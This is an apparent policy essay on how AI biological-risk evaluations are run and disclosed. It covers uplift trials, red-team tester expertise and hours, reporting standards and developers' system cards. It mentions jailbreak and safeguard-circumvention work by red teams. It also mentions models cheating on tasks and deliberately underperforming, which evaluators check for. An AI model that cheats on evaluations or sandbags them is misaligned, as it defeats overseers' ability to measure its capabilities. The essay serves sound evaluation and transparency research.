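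They submitted their final design in December 1966, and the experiment ended on 10 April 1967, after a test on paper. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Dobson later recalled being told that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

At the time, the public could know that the experiment had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explained to officials with clearance, in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, that almost any further detail was secret. The physicists' biographies became public only after the government released the summary report in the 1990s, with most of the design removed. Readers today therefore know who did the work, for how long and under which rules, but can't inspect the result.

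The success was alarming because the three physicists were new to bomb design. A design by veterans of the wartime bomb project would not have shown whether newcomers could produce one. It would have been little comfort if the three had failed, because a real country could have hired more people with better preparation.

The more ordinary the three physicists were, the more alarming the result. Dobson and colleagues describe them as typical of the PhD physicists the laboratory hired, with no training in hydrodynamics or in the theory of how neutrons spread. But when someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and he placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, according to the National Security Archive. They could accurately be described either as recent graduates with no weapons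 training or as three of the country's better young physicists, though the first description sounds more worrying.

In an appendix to the summary report, Dobson and Selden set out what they had known about nuclear weapons beforehand. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken one semester. They listed lectures, open days and even the laboratory buildings they had entered, so that a reader could check for leaks of secret information. An account like this is more useful than a list of degrees because it shows how far the physicists were from being weapons designers.

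The sources differ on how much work went into the design itself. Frank puts the total effort at three years of one person's work. The physicists estimated in the summary report that about half a year of this went into writing up the design, which leaves about two and a half years for the design itself. According to the later briefing, almost half of the total went into the final report and other documents, which leaves not much more than one and a half years.

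The conditions were also generous. The rules required the physicists to assume that any material could be made into any shape, and the laboratory ran calculations for them. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) stresses that a design on paper is far from a working bomb. Its author also suspects that three physicists who were more advanced, with relevant experience and some engineering and chemistry, might have had a different result, but calls this a hunch.

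The physicists' interests also affected the result. They chose a harder type of bomb partly because they found it a more appealing problem, although they could have submitted a simpler design much sooner. Two of the laboratory's physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, commented that a real government might care more about quick results. Biologists who test models may also be drawn to scientifically interesting questions, while an attacker would settle for whatever works. A strong team can miss a crude but dangerous use of a model because nobody on it would think of working that way.

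### When novices are the right testers

If developers are worried about novices, experts can be the wrong people to test. An expert may already know what a model tells them and gain nothing from it, while a novice would gain a lot. An expert may also succeed only by correcting the model's mistakes, which a novice couldn't do. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern help for people with basic training, so studies of such people provide the most direct evidence.

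An early study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, taught the participants about prompting methods, common jailbreaks and the mistakes that models make.

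The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but they also had a different version of it.

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Doctorate and professional laboratory work | At least one university biology course |
| Model | Research-only GPT-4 that did not refuse | Standard GPT-4 |
| Daily use of language models | Very few | About half |
| Conversations with a refusal | About 1% | About 10% |
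| Gain in accuracy, out of 10 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness, out of 10 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The larger gain could have come from the experts' better questions or from the model refusing less often. The research version also differed in other ways, in one example listing 18 items where the standard version listed 10. Some students spent time trying to get around refusals, which the experts had little need to do. The gap in refusals may be smaller than it appears in the table, because a second count, which included technical errors, found 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts.

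OpenAI gave the research version only to the vetted experts because of the risk of misuse, and thought that it would also make up for their lack of practice with models. Those are reasonable grounds, but they leave the study unable to show how much expertise matters. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to give some experts the standard model or some students the research version. OpenAI cautions against comparing the groups, mainly because the students were older and better educated than it had expected.

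The comparisons within each group are sounder because participants were randomly assigned to have the model or not. None of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. The study could detect only very large effects, since just 25 people in each group had GPT-4. The model also had no web browsing or other tools. The students' results were at best weak evidence that GPT-4 would not help a novice, because the students had little time and no helpful-only model. Participants typically finished all five tasks in about three hours.

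### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The OpenAI study measured written answers, but making a weapon also requires laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work directly. The study recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many of them already knew some biology.

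Everyone received four hours of general training in using language models. The study then randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which doesn't remove the refusals they learned in training. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials, and nobody gave them protocols or technical help.

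Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. An uplift study's detection probability is its statistical power, the chance of finding an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A reader who initially saw a 30% chance that the models double a novice's odds should still see about a 22% chance after this null result.

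The partial results looked better for the models. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. The team later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but not against a moderate one.

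It also gives a reason to distrust experts' guesses about what novices can do. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, especially the one for people with models. But growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, was easier than the researchers had expected. An expert red-teamer who decides that a novice couldn't use an answer is making the same sort of prediction.

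The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, which someone with more skill might have noticed. But heavier users did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient novices might have achieved more, and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

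An attacker can spend far more than four hours learning to use a model, so the best stand-in for a determined novice is someone new to biology but practised with models. Some of the people in the study by Zhang and colleagues fit that description, since they had experience of prompting or evaluating models. The novices in that study gained much more from the models, scoring 28% on the virology test with them and 5% without. But their tasks were all on a computer, so the larger gain may have more to do with the kind of work than with their skill with models.

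### Do experts find more?

There is little published evidence that experts find more in red-teaming than other people, though it seems obvious that they would. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and some exercises set no requirements for testers. No published study appears to compare experts and non-experts directly, with the same model, time and graders.

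Results from separate exercises are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight published grading methods to identical model responses and got different success rates. Two of the methods gave opposite results for which of two models was more vulnerable. If an exercise with experts reports twice as many successes as one with crowdworkers, differences in grading may account for the gap.

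The instructions given to testers can also matter. In their own experiment, Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 versions of instructions adapted from real exercises. There were more successful attacks when the instructions included examples of harm, and fewer when they defined harm explicitly. Human experts may respond differently, but the finding suggests that the same team could produce different results with different instructions.

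In a sample of conversations from the 2024 study, OpenAI found that experts asked more detailed questions, while students appeared to send more messages overall. Detailed questions should help testers find rare knowledge, and persistence should help them get past refusals. The case for using experts is probably strongest for the higher thresholds, where a crowdworker wouldn't know what to ask.

### Unnamed testers and very small teams

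Evaluators have good reasons not to name individual testers, who may know things that a malicious person would want to learn. But a report can show that testers were suited to the job without naming them. OpenAI, for example, did not name the specialist who graded the answers in its 2024 study, but said the person was a virologist at Gryphon Scientific with more than a decade of experience in assessing threats from scientific research.

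Other descriptions are less detailed. SecureBio's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment describes the manual testers as employees with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics, but doesn't give their number or years of experience. The reader does at least know which organisation they work for. If a developer says only that "external contractors with biology expertise" found nothing, the reader can't look up the contractor's earlier work or find out whether it has tested a model before. The phrase could cover anything from a specialist biosecurity firm to a few graduate students hired for a week. I would treat such a null result as coming from weak testers until the developer gives a reason to think otherwise.

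When a team of testers is very small, the result depends heavily on who happened to take part. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, individual use of the models over eight weeks ranged from close to zero to 1.4 million tokens, so a study with three such people might by chance include only light users. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. If ten novices with a model all fail at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Zhang and colleagues' own study has a milder form of the problem, because only ten people answered its written and multiple-choice questions. Each of them answered many questions, which gives a better picture of those ten people but not of novices in general.

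A small team may also have to rely on one expert to choose the questions, run the conversations and grade the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the graders did not know which participants had used the model, and a second expert checked the scores. A specialist grading conversations they ran themselves can't be blind in this way. If they expect the model to fail, they may stop too early or mark an unfamiliar but workable idea as wrong, and a team of two or three may have nobody else who knows the subject well enough to notice.

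## What should be disclosed, and what held back?

Several organisations now advise developers and evaluators on what to publish after testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Most of the advice concerns the version of the model and the set-up of the test. Less of it covers how much time people spent, and very little covers who they were. Much of the advice also leaves out red-teaming, the method where readers most need to know both.

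### STREAM's three elicitation criteria

The most detailed advice is in STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria. A model report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum version and a full point for meeting it completely. The information has to be in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper or an outside evaluator's report.

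Three of the criteria concern elicitation. The first is about which version of the model was tested. At a minimum, the developer has to state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards. If none was identical, full credit also requires an estimate of how their capability differed from that of the released model. A rough estimate is enough, such as a comparison on one benchmark or a description of how much extra training the released version received. Such an estimate would have helped readers of the GPT-5.5 system card, which described the checkpoints SecureBio tested only as slightly different from the deployed model.

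The next criterion, on safeguards, requires the developer at minimum to state which ones were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, the developer must describe how rigorous those attempts were, "e.g. in time spent", or explain why it made none. If refusals affected the results, it should also report how many questions the model refused.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample answer for an invented model. In it, an internal red team develops 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways around content filters and three methods for recovering knowledge that training had removed. The work takes 240 person-hours over six weeks, the equivalent of one person working full time. Readers told only that a red team worked for six weeks would probably assume a larger effort, so it helps to report both numbers.

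The last of the three covers the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. At a minimum, the developer states for each test how testers prompted the model, how many answers they collected and which they kept, and whether they used tools, a harness or fine-tuning. Full credit requires much more detail, including the fine-tuning data, how testers designed their prompts, and the limits on time and text. McCaslin and colleagues argue that because outsiders can't easily verify whether testers drew out a model's full abilities, they need enough detail to judge the attempt for themselves.

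The sample answer here describes six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, plus 120 hours from outside red-teamers and 40 hours of advice from domain experts. At 40 hours a week, the researchers worked 1,920 hours, so the experts contributed about 2% of the total. Readers would not guess this from a phrase such as "over 2,000 hours of work, with input from domain experts".

However, these figures appear only in the sample answers. The criterion on methods does not require staff hours, and the criterion on safeguards mentions time only as one way to show rigour. A developer could earn full credit on all three criteria without revealing how long anyone spent on prompts or the harness, or describing the people who did this work. STREAM does require developers to report the qualifications of the people who grade answers, write the answer key, or provide the human baseline scores.

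Some of the remaining criteria also apply to null results. Developers have to state what score, if any, would be strong evidence that the model lacks a capability, and whether they chose that score before running the test. They also have to report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. These criteria concern the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear account of a bad test.

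### No standard yet for red-teaming

Version 1 of STREAM covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to be useful for red-teaming and uplift studies too, but warn that meeting them would not be enough for those studies. They briefly discuss uplift studies in an appendix, but not red-teaming. They planned to update the standard, but Reed and colleagues were still working with version 1 in October 2025, and no later version appears to have come out.

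A version of the criteria for red-teaming would have to require more detail about the people doing the testing. If OpenAI had applied the current criteria to the conversations between SecureBio's three experts and GPT-5.5, readers would have learned which checkpoints the experts used, which safeguards were on and how often the model refused, but not how the experts divided the 22 hours or how much practice they had with language models.

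STREAM's rule for graders would be a good starting point. At minimum, developers must state the graders' specific qualifications and any institution they belong to. For full credit, they must also state how many graders there were and how they recruited them. Developers can leave out anything likely to identify an individual. The same rule could also apply to red-teamers, with an added question about their experience with AI models.

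*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teaming reports also rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. When a verdict of "below the threshold" rests on a judgement that the model gave some help but not enough to count, readers can't assess that judgement without knowing what the testers compared the model's help with.

Governments have also started with automated tests. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has drafted voluntary guidelines on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, which include a section on analysing and reporting results. Ten governments and the institutes they support built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their guidance does not cover red-teaming, uplift studies, tests that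 need expert judgement or the interpretation of results.

The network advises evaluators who keep adjusting a test to document every change, why they made it and how it affected the results. This advice would also suit manual red teams, which could publish their records with the hazardous parts removed. Readers could then see whether the testers tried several unrelated approaches or many variations on one.

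In November 2026 NIST published a first draft of guidance on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence". NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. There is still no equivalent guidance for expert red-teaming. Anthropic's advice from the same month, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), does not provide one, because it covers how a model responds to risky requests, not what the model is capable of.

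### Lists for outside evaluators

OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations, from May 2026, is the fullest statement by a developer of what outside evaluators should report. OpenAI wants reports to include:

- the claim that the test is meant to support
- what the tasks involve
- the system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, in steps, tokens, attempts, running time and cost
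- the elicitation methods
- the checks for anything that could distort the result, such as refusals, cheating or deliberate underperformance

The checks can change a result considerably, as they did in METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier example given by OpenAI, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers discounted successes that came from cheating. A reader who saw only the final figure would not know how much it depended on the reviewers' decisions.

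The item on claims addresses a common confusion in biology about what a test result applies to. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has convened a working group on what different biological tests can establish. A test may concern the underlying model, a complete system, its safeguards, or the effect on human performance, and a finding about one of these doesn't automatically apply to the others. NTI adds that none of these tests directly measures biological risk. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is also no agreed way to tell whether safeguards are effective.

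OpenAI's list has no item for the testers' qualifications or working hours. Everything in its budget describes the model's effort. This suits a hacking test in which a computer decides whether the model succeeded, but it is a poor fit for a virologist who spends an afternoon questioning a model, because the number of tokens in that conversation is a poor measure of how searching the questions were. The list is also subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI does not say who decides when those concerns apply.

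If the Appia Foundation, a new body that OpenAI helped to found, models its criteria for biological tests on the playbook, those criteria may leave out the testers too. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that assessors can check, and presents the playbook as part of the same effort.

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is a more general guide that the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for the international network, published on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED). It proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The last item is unusual, and it is useful because an evaluator that depends on a developer for access or income has a reason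 to avoid offending it, and readers can't allow for this unless they know about the relationship. The guide doesn't cover how many hours people spend questioning a model or what qualifications they have.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency". That is true of the post's general principle, but its exceptions are broad. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to leave out of public reports on misuse every feature of the test that could help a malicious actor, including parts of the protocol and the measures used. Under this rule, a cautious evaluator could withhold nearly everything about a biological test. Even then, the institute asks evaluators to give a high-level description and facts about how they created and validated their questions.

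The Canadian post also mentions a report template from CAISI and warns that templates have to remain flexible. In its published assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, CAISI sets its own results beside the developer's and comments on the developer's claims. A report on a biological test could usefully treat the testing process the same way, by placing the developer's account of the testers' access and hours next to the testers' own.

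### The Forum's three tiers

Of these documents, only the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, from March 2025, were written specifically for biological tests of every kind, including red-teaming. The Forum sorts 18 categories of information by who should see them.

| Tier | Who sees it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, participants, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
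| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, details of model enhancements |
| 3 | Those responsible for reducing the risk, such as the developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The Forum places the testers' profile in the public tier. It wants reports to cover their expertise in biology and their training or experience with the model. Red-teamers need both, but the other documents rarely include questions about the second. Depending on the results, the Forum allows some developers to keep the profile general to avoid drawing attention to a particular danger.

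Eight of the 18 categories can move between tiers depending on what the test found. For example, developers should normally name the models they tested, unless that would point readers to an unreleased model that is unusually good at giving dangerous help. They can share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The tiers and STREAM nearly conflict over fine-tuning. To get full credit under STREAM, developers must describe the dataset they used, but the Forum keeps the specific training data for biological benchmarks private even from trusted networks. A general description would probably satisfy both. For example, a developer could state that it used 500 questions about laboratory faults, written by virologists, without showing any of them. Readers could then ask whether the training matched the test.

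### What the law requires

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The international network notes that the Code's safety chapter requires tests to be reproducible and valid, both for the conditions tested and for the real world. The Code also expects strong elicitation, evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators.

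These demands are stronger than those in the voluntary guides, but they mostly benefit the regulator rather than the public. Developers report to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may get a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive material. The AI Office could therefore learn how well qualified the testers were when everyone else learns only that a test took place.

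California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and it sets no minimum for evaluators' hours, access or qualifications. A developer could arguably meet the disclosure requirement on outside evaluators with a sentence or two.

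SB 53 sets stricter rules for what developers hold back. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. These explanations may help readers tell whether a company removed a test method because it is dangerous or because it is commercially valuable. Developers must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

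New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Legislators have since amended it to follow California's law closely, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes one reporting format that would serve both state laws and the EU Code, but it addresses a different problem, the risks from models that companies use internally before release.

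The next table compares what the main documents cover. The EU entry describes how developers should carry out tests, and most of that information does not have to be made public.

| Document | Access | Effort | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Versions, difference from the released model, active safeguards | Prompting, tools, fine-tuning and run limits; staff time only as an example | Graders, question writers and human baseline, but not red-teamers |
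| Reporting tiers (Frontier Model Forum) | Models tested, unless naming them is risky | Hours and general principles may be public; details for trusted networks | Testers' biology and experience with the model |
| Playbook (OpenAI) | Model, settings, tools, safeguards | Harness, methods, tokens, attempts, running time, cost | No item |
| Canadian post (ISED) | Model version and settings | Method and protocol, without adversarial details | No item on qualifications; conflicts of interest |
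| Network guidance (international network) | Prompts and model settings | Each change to the test and its effect | Expert-led tests out of scope |
| EU Code | Appropriate access | Strong elicitation, adequate resources | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk |
| SB 53 | No specific item | No specific item | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement |

### Should elicitation methods be public?

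The Forum's members and advisers did not agree on how much developers should publish about "model enhancements", its term for elicitation techniques such as harnesses and fine-tuning. The tiers reserve the details for trusted networks. In a footnote, the Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted them public, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the first tier. It also suggests there that developers could publish the hours they spent and "high-level principles (e.g., tool-use)".

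Past test results are a strong argument for making the methods public. A prompt, a harness or a few training examples can decide whether a model shows a skill at all, so a reader who doesn't know the methods can't tell a weak search from a thorough one. McCaslin and colleagues cite the observation that reporting only "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than naming the type of data and the method used.

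Public methods also let more people find mistakes. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share details with government institutes, but that testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure. A wider group of reviewers could catch mistakes that a few hurried ones miss. For example, Reed and colleagues suggest that an easier question format had hidden o3's improvement over o1, which they could do only because they knew which format OpenAI had used.

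Some of the secrecy may also be unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* accepts that developers may withhold methods and results to avoid spreading hazardous information, but doubts that this fully explains the secrecy. Many elicitation techniques are already public, and McCaslin and colleagues think moderately sophisticated actors could use them. Disclosing that testers used a common technique gives such actors little they don't already have.

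The case for secrecy is strongest when a technique for getting dangerous help from a model has worked. An attacker who has to find one may need hundreds of hours, or may give up. Publishing the technique removes most of that work. It also shows the attacker that the model has something worth extracting, which is the Forum's main worry. The Canadian institute warns that a full account of a misuse test could serve as a step-by-step guide to attacking the model.

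Fixing the problem before publishing, as software companies do with security flaws, works for only some techniques. A developer can block a jailbreak on its own servers and describe it a year later. But if the technique involves fine-tuning a model whose weights are already public, nobody can withdraw the model or stop people from training it. The OpenAI team that fine-tuned gpt-oss kept its full recipe private for this reason.

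Each side has a point, partly because "model enhancements" covers very different things. It is dangerous to disclose the wording of a successful jailbreak or training examples that contain correct answers to hazardous questions. It is mostly harmless to disclose the name of the harness, the tools it offered, the token limit, the number of attempts, the number of training examples, or the fact that scores had stopped rising. The Forum's second tier groups all of these together, although a developer could separate them fairly easily.

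The compromise in the footnote makes the least informative part public. The number of hours means little without the methods, and "tool use", stated as a general principle, could mean a web browser or a full set of protein design software. Fine-tuning can recover skills that careful prompting misses, so a reader who knew that a team had fine-tuned on examples from a similar test would have good reason to trust its null result more than one from prompting alone. Disclosing this would tell an attacker almost nothing, because the technique is already published.

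STREAM strikes a better balance. Under it, developers describe the kinds of methods, the data and the limits. They can leave out details that would help someone defeat the safeguards, provided they share those details with an independent party, such as a government institute. STREAM requires example prompts only where possible. In biology, developers may have to withhold most prompts written by experts, because an expert's question can itself be informative.

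### Claims that a model lacks a capability

According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer makes an "inability safety claim". This is a claim that a model lacks a certain capability, made to help argue that the model is safe to release. These experts say that publishing the details should be less dangerous in this case, because the evaluators have already looked for the capability and not found it. They also say that outsiders need to be able to review the search, because the claim depends on how well the evaluators looked.

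The second reason is better. A developer can support a positive finding by privately showing a government one convincing example, but its main evidence for a null result is the methods it used.

The first reason assumes that the null result is correct. If the test missed a capability the model has, a detailed account of the test would not contain a method that worked, but it could include an expert's list of the topics most worth probing. So publishing the methods is safer after a null result, but not completely safe, and example questions need the same review as after a positive finding.

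A policy of greater openness about null results can also give away positive ones. The Forum expects that developers who find a threshold has been crossed may keep most of the details private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. If developers explain their null results fully, readers will learn to treat a brief account as a sign that the testers found something.

A brief account can strongly suggest that a test found something dangerous. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of such a finding, and knows that the developer publishes full accounts of 90% of null results but only 10% of positive ones, with brief accounts of the rest. A brief account then raises the reader's estimate to 79%. If the developer gave brief accounts of half its null results instead of 10%, perhaps to protect commercial methods, the estimate would rise only to 44%. Developers who want to keep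 positive findings quiet therefore have a reason to withhold details of null results as well.

Withholding a finding can suggest that it is dangerous. This matters less for a whole model than for individual tests and topics, because developers usually publish their overall verdict on a model. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that it treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology. But if a report describes four areas of biology in detail and gives a single line to a fifth, it may direct attackers to the area that the developer least wanted to discuss.

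Developers can avoid most of this by deciding what to publish before they know the result. Many details of how a test was run are about equally safe to publish whatever it finds, such as the model version, the safeguards, the dates of access, and the number of testers and their qualifications. If a developer publishes these every time, readers can't infer the result from whether they appear. Developers can't treat example tasks and successful methods the same way, because the danger of publishing them depends on what the test finds.

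Even reporting the number of hours worked can reveal a result if testers stop when they succeed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes red-teaming exercises as ending once harmful content appears. If a team planned 40 hours and reported nine, a reader could guess that it had succeeded, and an attacker would know roughly how long success takes. Testers can prevent this by working for the full planned time whatever they find. The extra hours would also show whether the first success was a fluke.

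Redaction labels like those SB 53 requires can have the same weakness. A passage removed for "public safety" is more likely to hide a model's success than one removed as a trade secret is. The label conceals a positive finding only if developers also use it when the model failed to answer dangerous questions.

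## What do published reports disclose?

System cards rarely include everything listed in the standards. In 2025, none of three leading developers described its elicitation fully enough to meet even STREAM's minimum. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is much more specific about automated tests. But its conclusion about novel weapons depends mainly on experts' judgement, and the card contains far less detail about how the experts worked.

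### Three system cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between 16 April and 27 June 2025. All three companies had promised to test their models for chemical and biological risks. The results describe the more open developers, because the survey left out those that had published no card for their main model or had written too little about these tests to allow a comparison.

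Two researchers usually scored each benchmark separately and recorded their reasons, although only one did the first round for Gemini. All three researchers then settled disagreements, mostly by consensus, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. A card partly met a criterion if it contained everything in STREAM's minimum version. Developers could keep sensitive details private without losing credit, provided a third party had vouched for those details.

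Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as the rules for human and for automated graders, which leaves 23 to count. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three cards, including eight that were met fully. This total combines the best parts of all three cards, and individual tests usually did much worse. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 criteria, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of the 19 that applied. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for its questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological threats.

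Many of the gaps would have been easy to fill. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. The missing human scores made a real difference. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the rest. (The comparison flatters the model on virology, where the experts had taken a harder version of the test.)

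No card even partly met any of the other seven criteria. One of these is that the card includes an example question. Anthropic used a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", and readers couldn't tell from its description whether the questions asked for facts or for plans. One example, with the dangerous parts removed, would have made this clear.

The three cards also did not meet the criterion on elicitation methods. Many cards give some of the details that its minimum version requires, but none of these three gave all of them for even one test.

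The companies also did not explain in any card what evidence would have led them to a different verdict. Anthropic published a warning score for each benchmark, and OpenAI had its indicative thresholds, but neither explained how it would combine several scores into a decision. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole while the science is young. They suggest that developers publish in advance which results would indicate a higher risk, and revise the list as they learn more.

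Without something like this, readers can't rule out that the company would have announced "below the threshold" whatever its testers found, in which case the announcement would provide no evidence about the results.

The survey is small, and Reed and colleagues say that reasonable people could disagree with some of the scores. They also thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. More seriously, they excluded red-teaming and uplift studies because STREAM does not yet cover them, so the survey can't show whether developers report how long red-teamers worked or what qualified them.

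### Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the world-leading specialists needed for a novel weapon. The evidence came from expert red-teaming, a tabletop exercise with the Frontier Design Group, and two automated tests developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The table compares what Anthropic disclosed about each.

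| | Expert red-teaming | Tabletop exercise | Automated CB-2 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | None | Partner organisation only | Partner organisation only |
| Credentials | Fields of expertise | Five PhD-level biologists, paired with language-model experts | For the RNA test, 57 human participants from the top of the job market |
| Time | Not given | 16 hours | 2 or 24 hours of tool use per attempt, with a limit on tokens |
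| Dates of access | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Version | Earlier helpful-only snapshot, in general | Earlier helpful-only snapshot, in general | Final version |
| Tools | Web search and research tools | Web search and research tools | GPU and standard scientific software |
| Fine-tuning on the task | None reported | None reported | None reported |

An outsider could nearly reconstruct the set-up of the automated tests. In one, the model received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicted the results for others and designed new ones. It had two hours of tool use and one million tokens per attempt. Anthropic ran each model eight times and plotted each run separately. This level of detail would probably earn at least partial credit for the elicitation criterion that no card met in 2025.

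Anthropic also published facts that reduce confidence in its own numbers. It had updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test and reported scores from both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic does not consider differences of this size meaningful, but a reader who saw only one set of scores might have thought one model was clearly ahead. Anthropic also doubts its DNA-screening test, because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might.

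OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes a dated list of changes, which is another useful practice. In September 2026, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and added the model's results on the new versions. Without such a list, a reader who returned to the card might not know why a result had changed.

Anthropic's expert red-teaming is much harder to assess. Anthropic describes a panel with experience in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity, drawn from inside and outside the company. It doesn't say how many hours the experts worked, how many years they have spent in laboratories or how much they have used language models. Readers have to work out the size of the panel from a chart on which each dot is one expert's rating. SecureBio published hours, fields and access dates for its work on GPT-5.5, so these facts are not too dangerous to share.

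The most important statement about effort is also the vaguest. Anthropic writes that better harnesses and prompts partly corrected the model's failures, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". That effort could have lasted an afternoon or several weeks, and could have involved one team rewording its prompts or several teams trying unrelated methods.

Some of the evidence is outside the system card. Anthropic publishes a card with each model and occasionally a risk report covering all its models. The Mythos 5.1 card refers readers to the August report for why Anthropic thinks the remaining risk from known weapons is low but not negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on how much the company redacts. This division avoids repetition, but STREAM gives no credit for details outside the card.

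### High scores that did not change the verdict

Mythos 5.1 did well on both automated tests of CB-2 skills. In the RNA test, it passed Anthropic's first warning level, the 75th percentile of human participants, for both prediction and design. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the American job market on this kind of task. In the other test, the model had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and its own reasoning beat a standard protein-prediction program.

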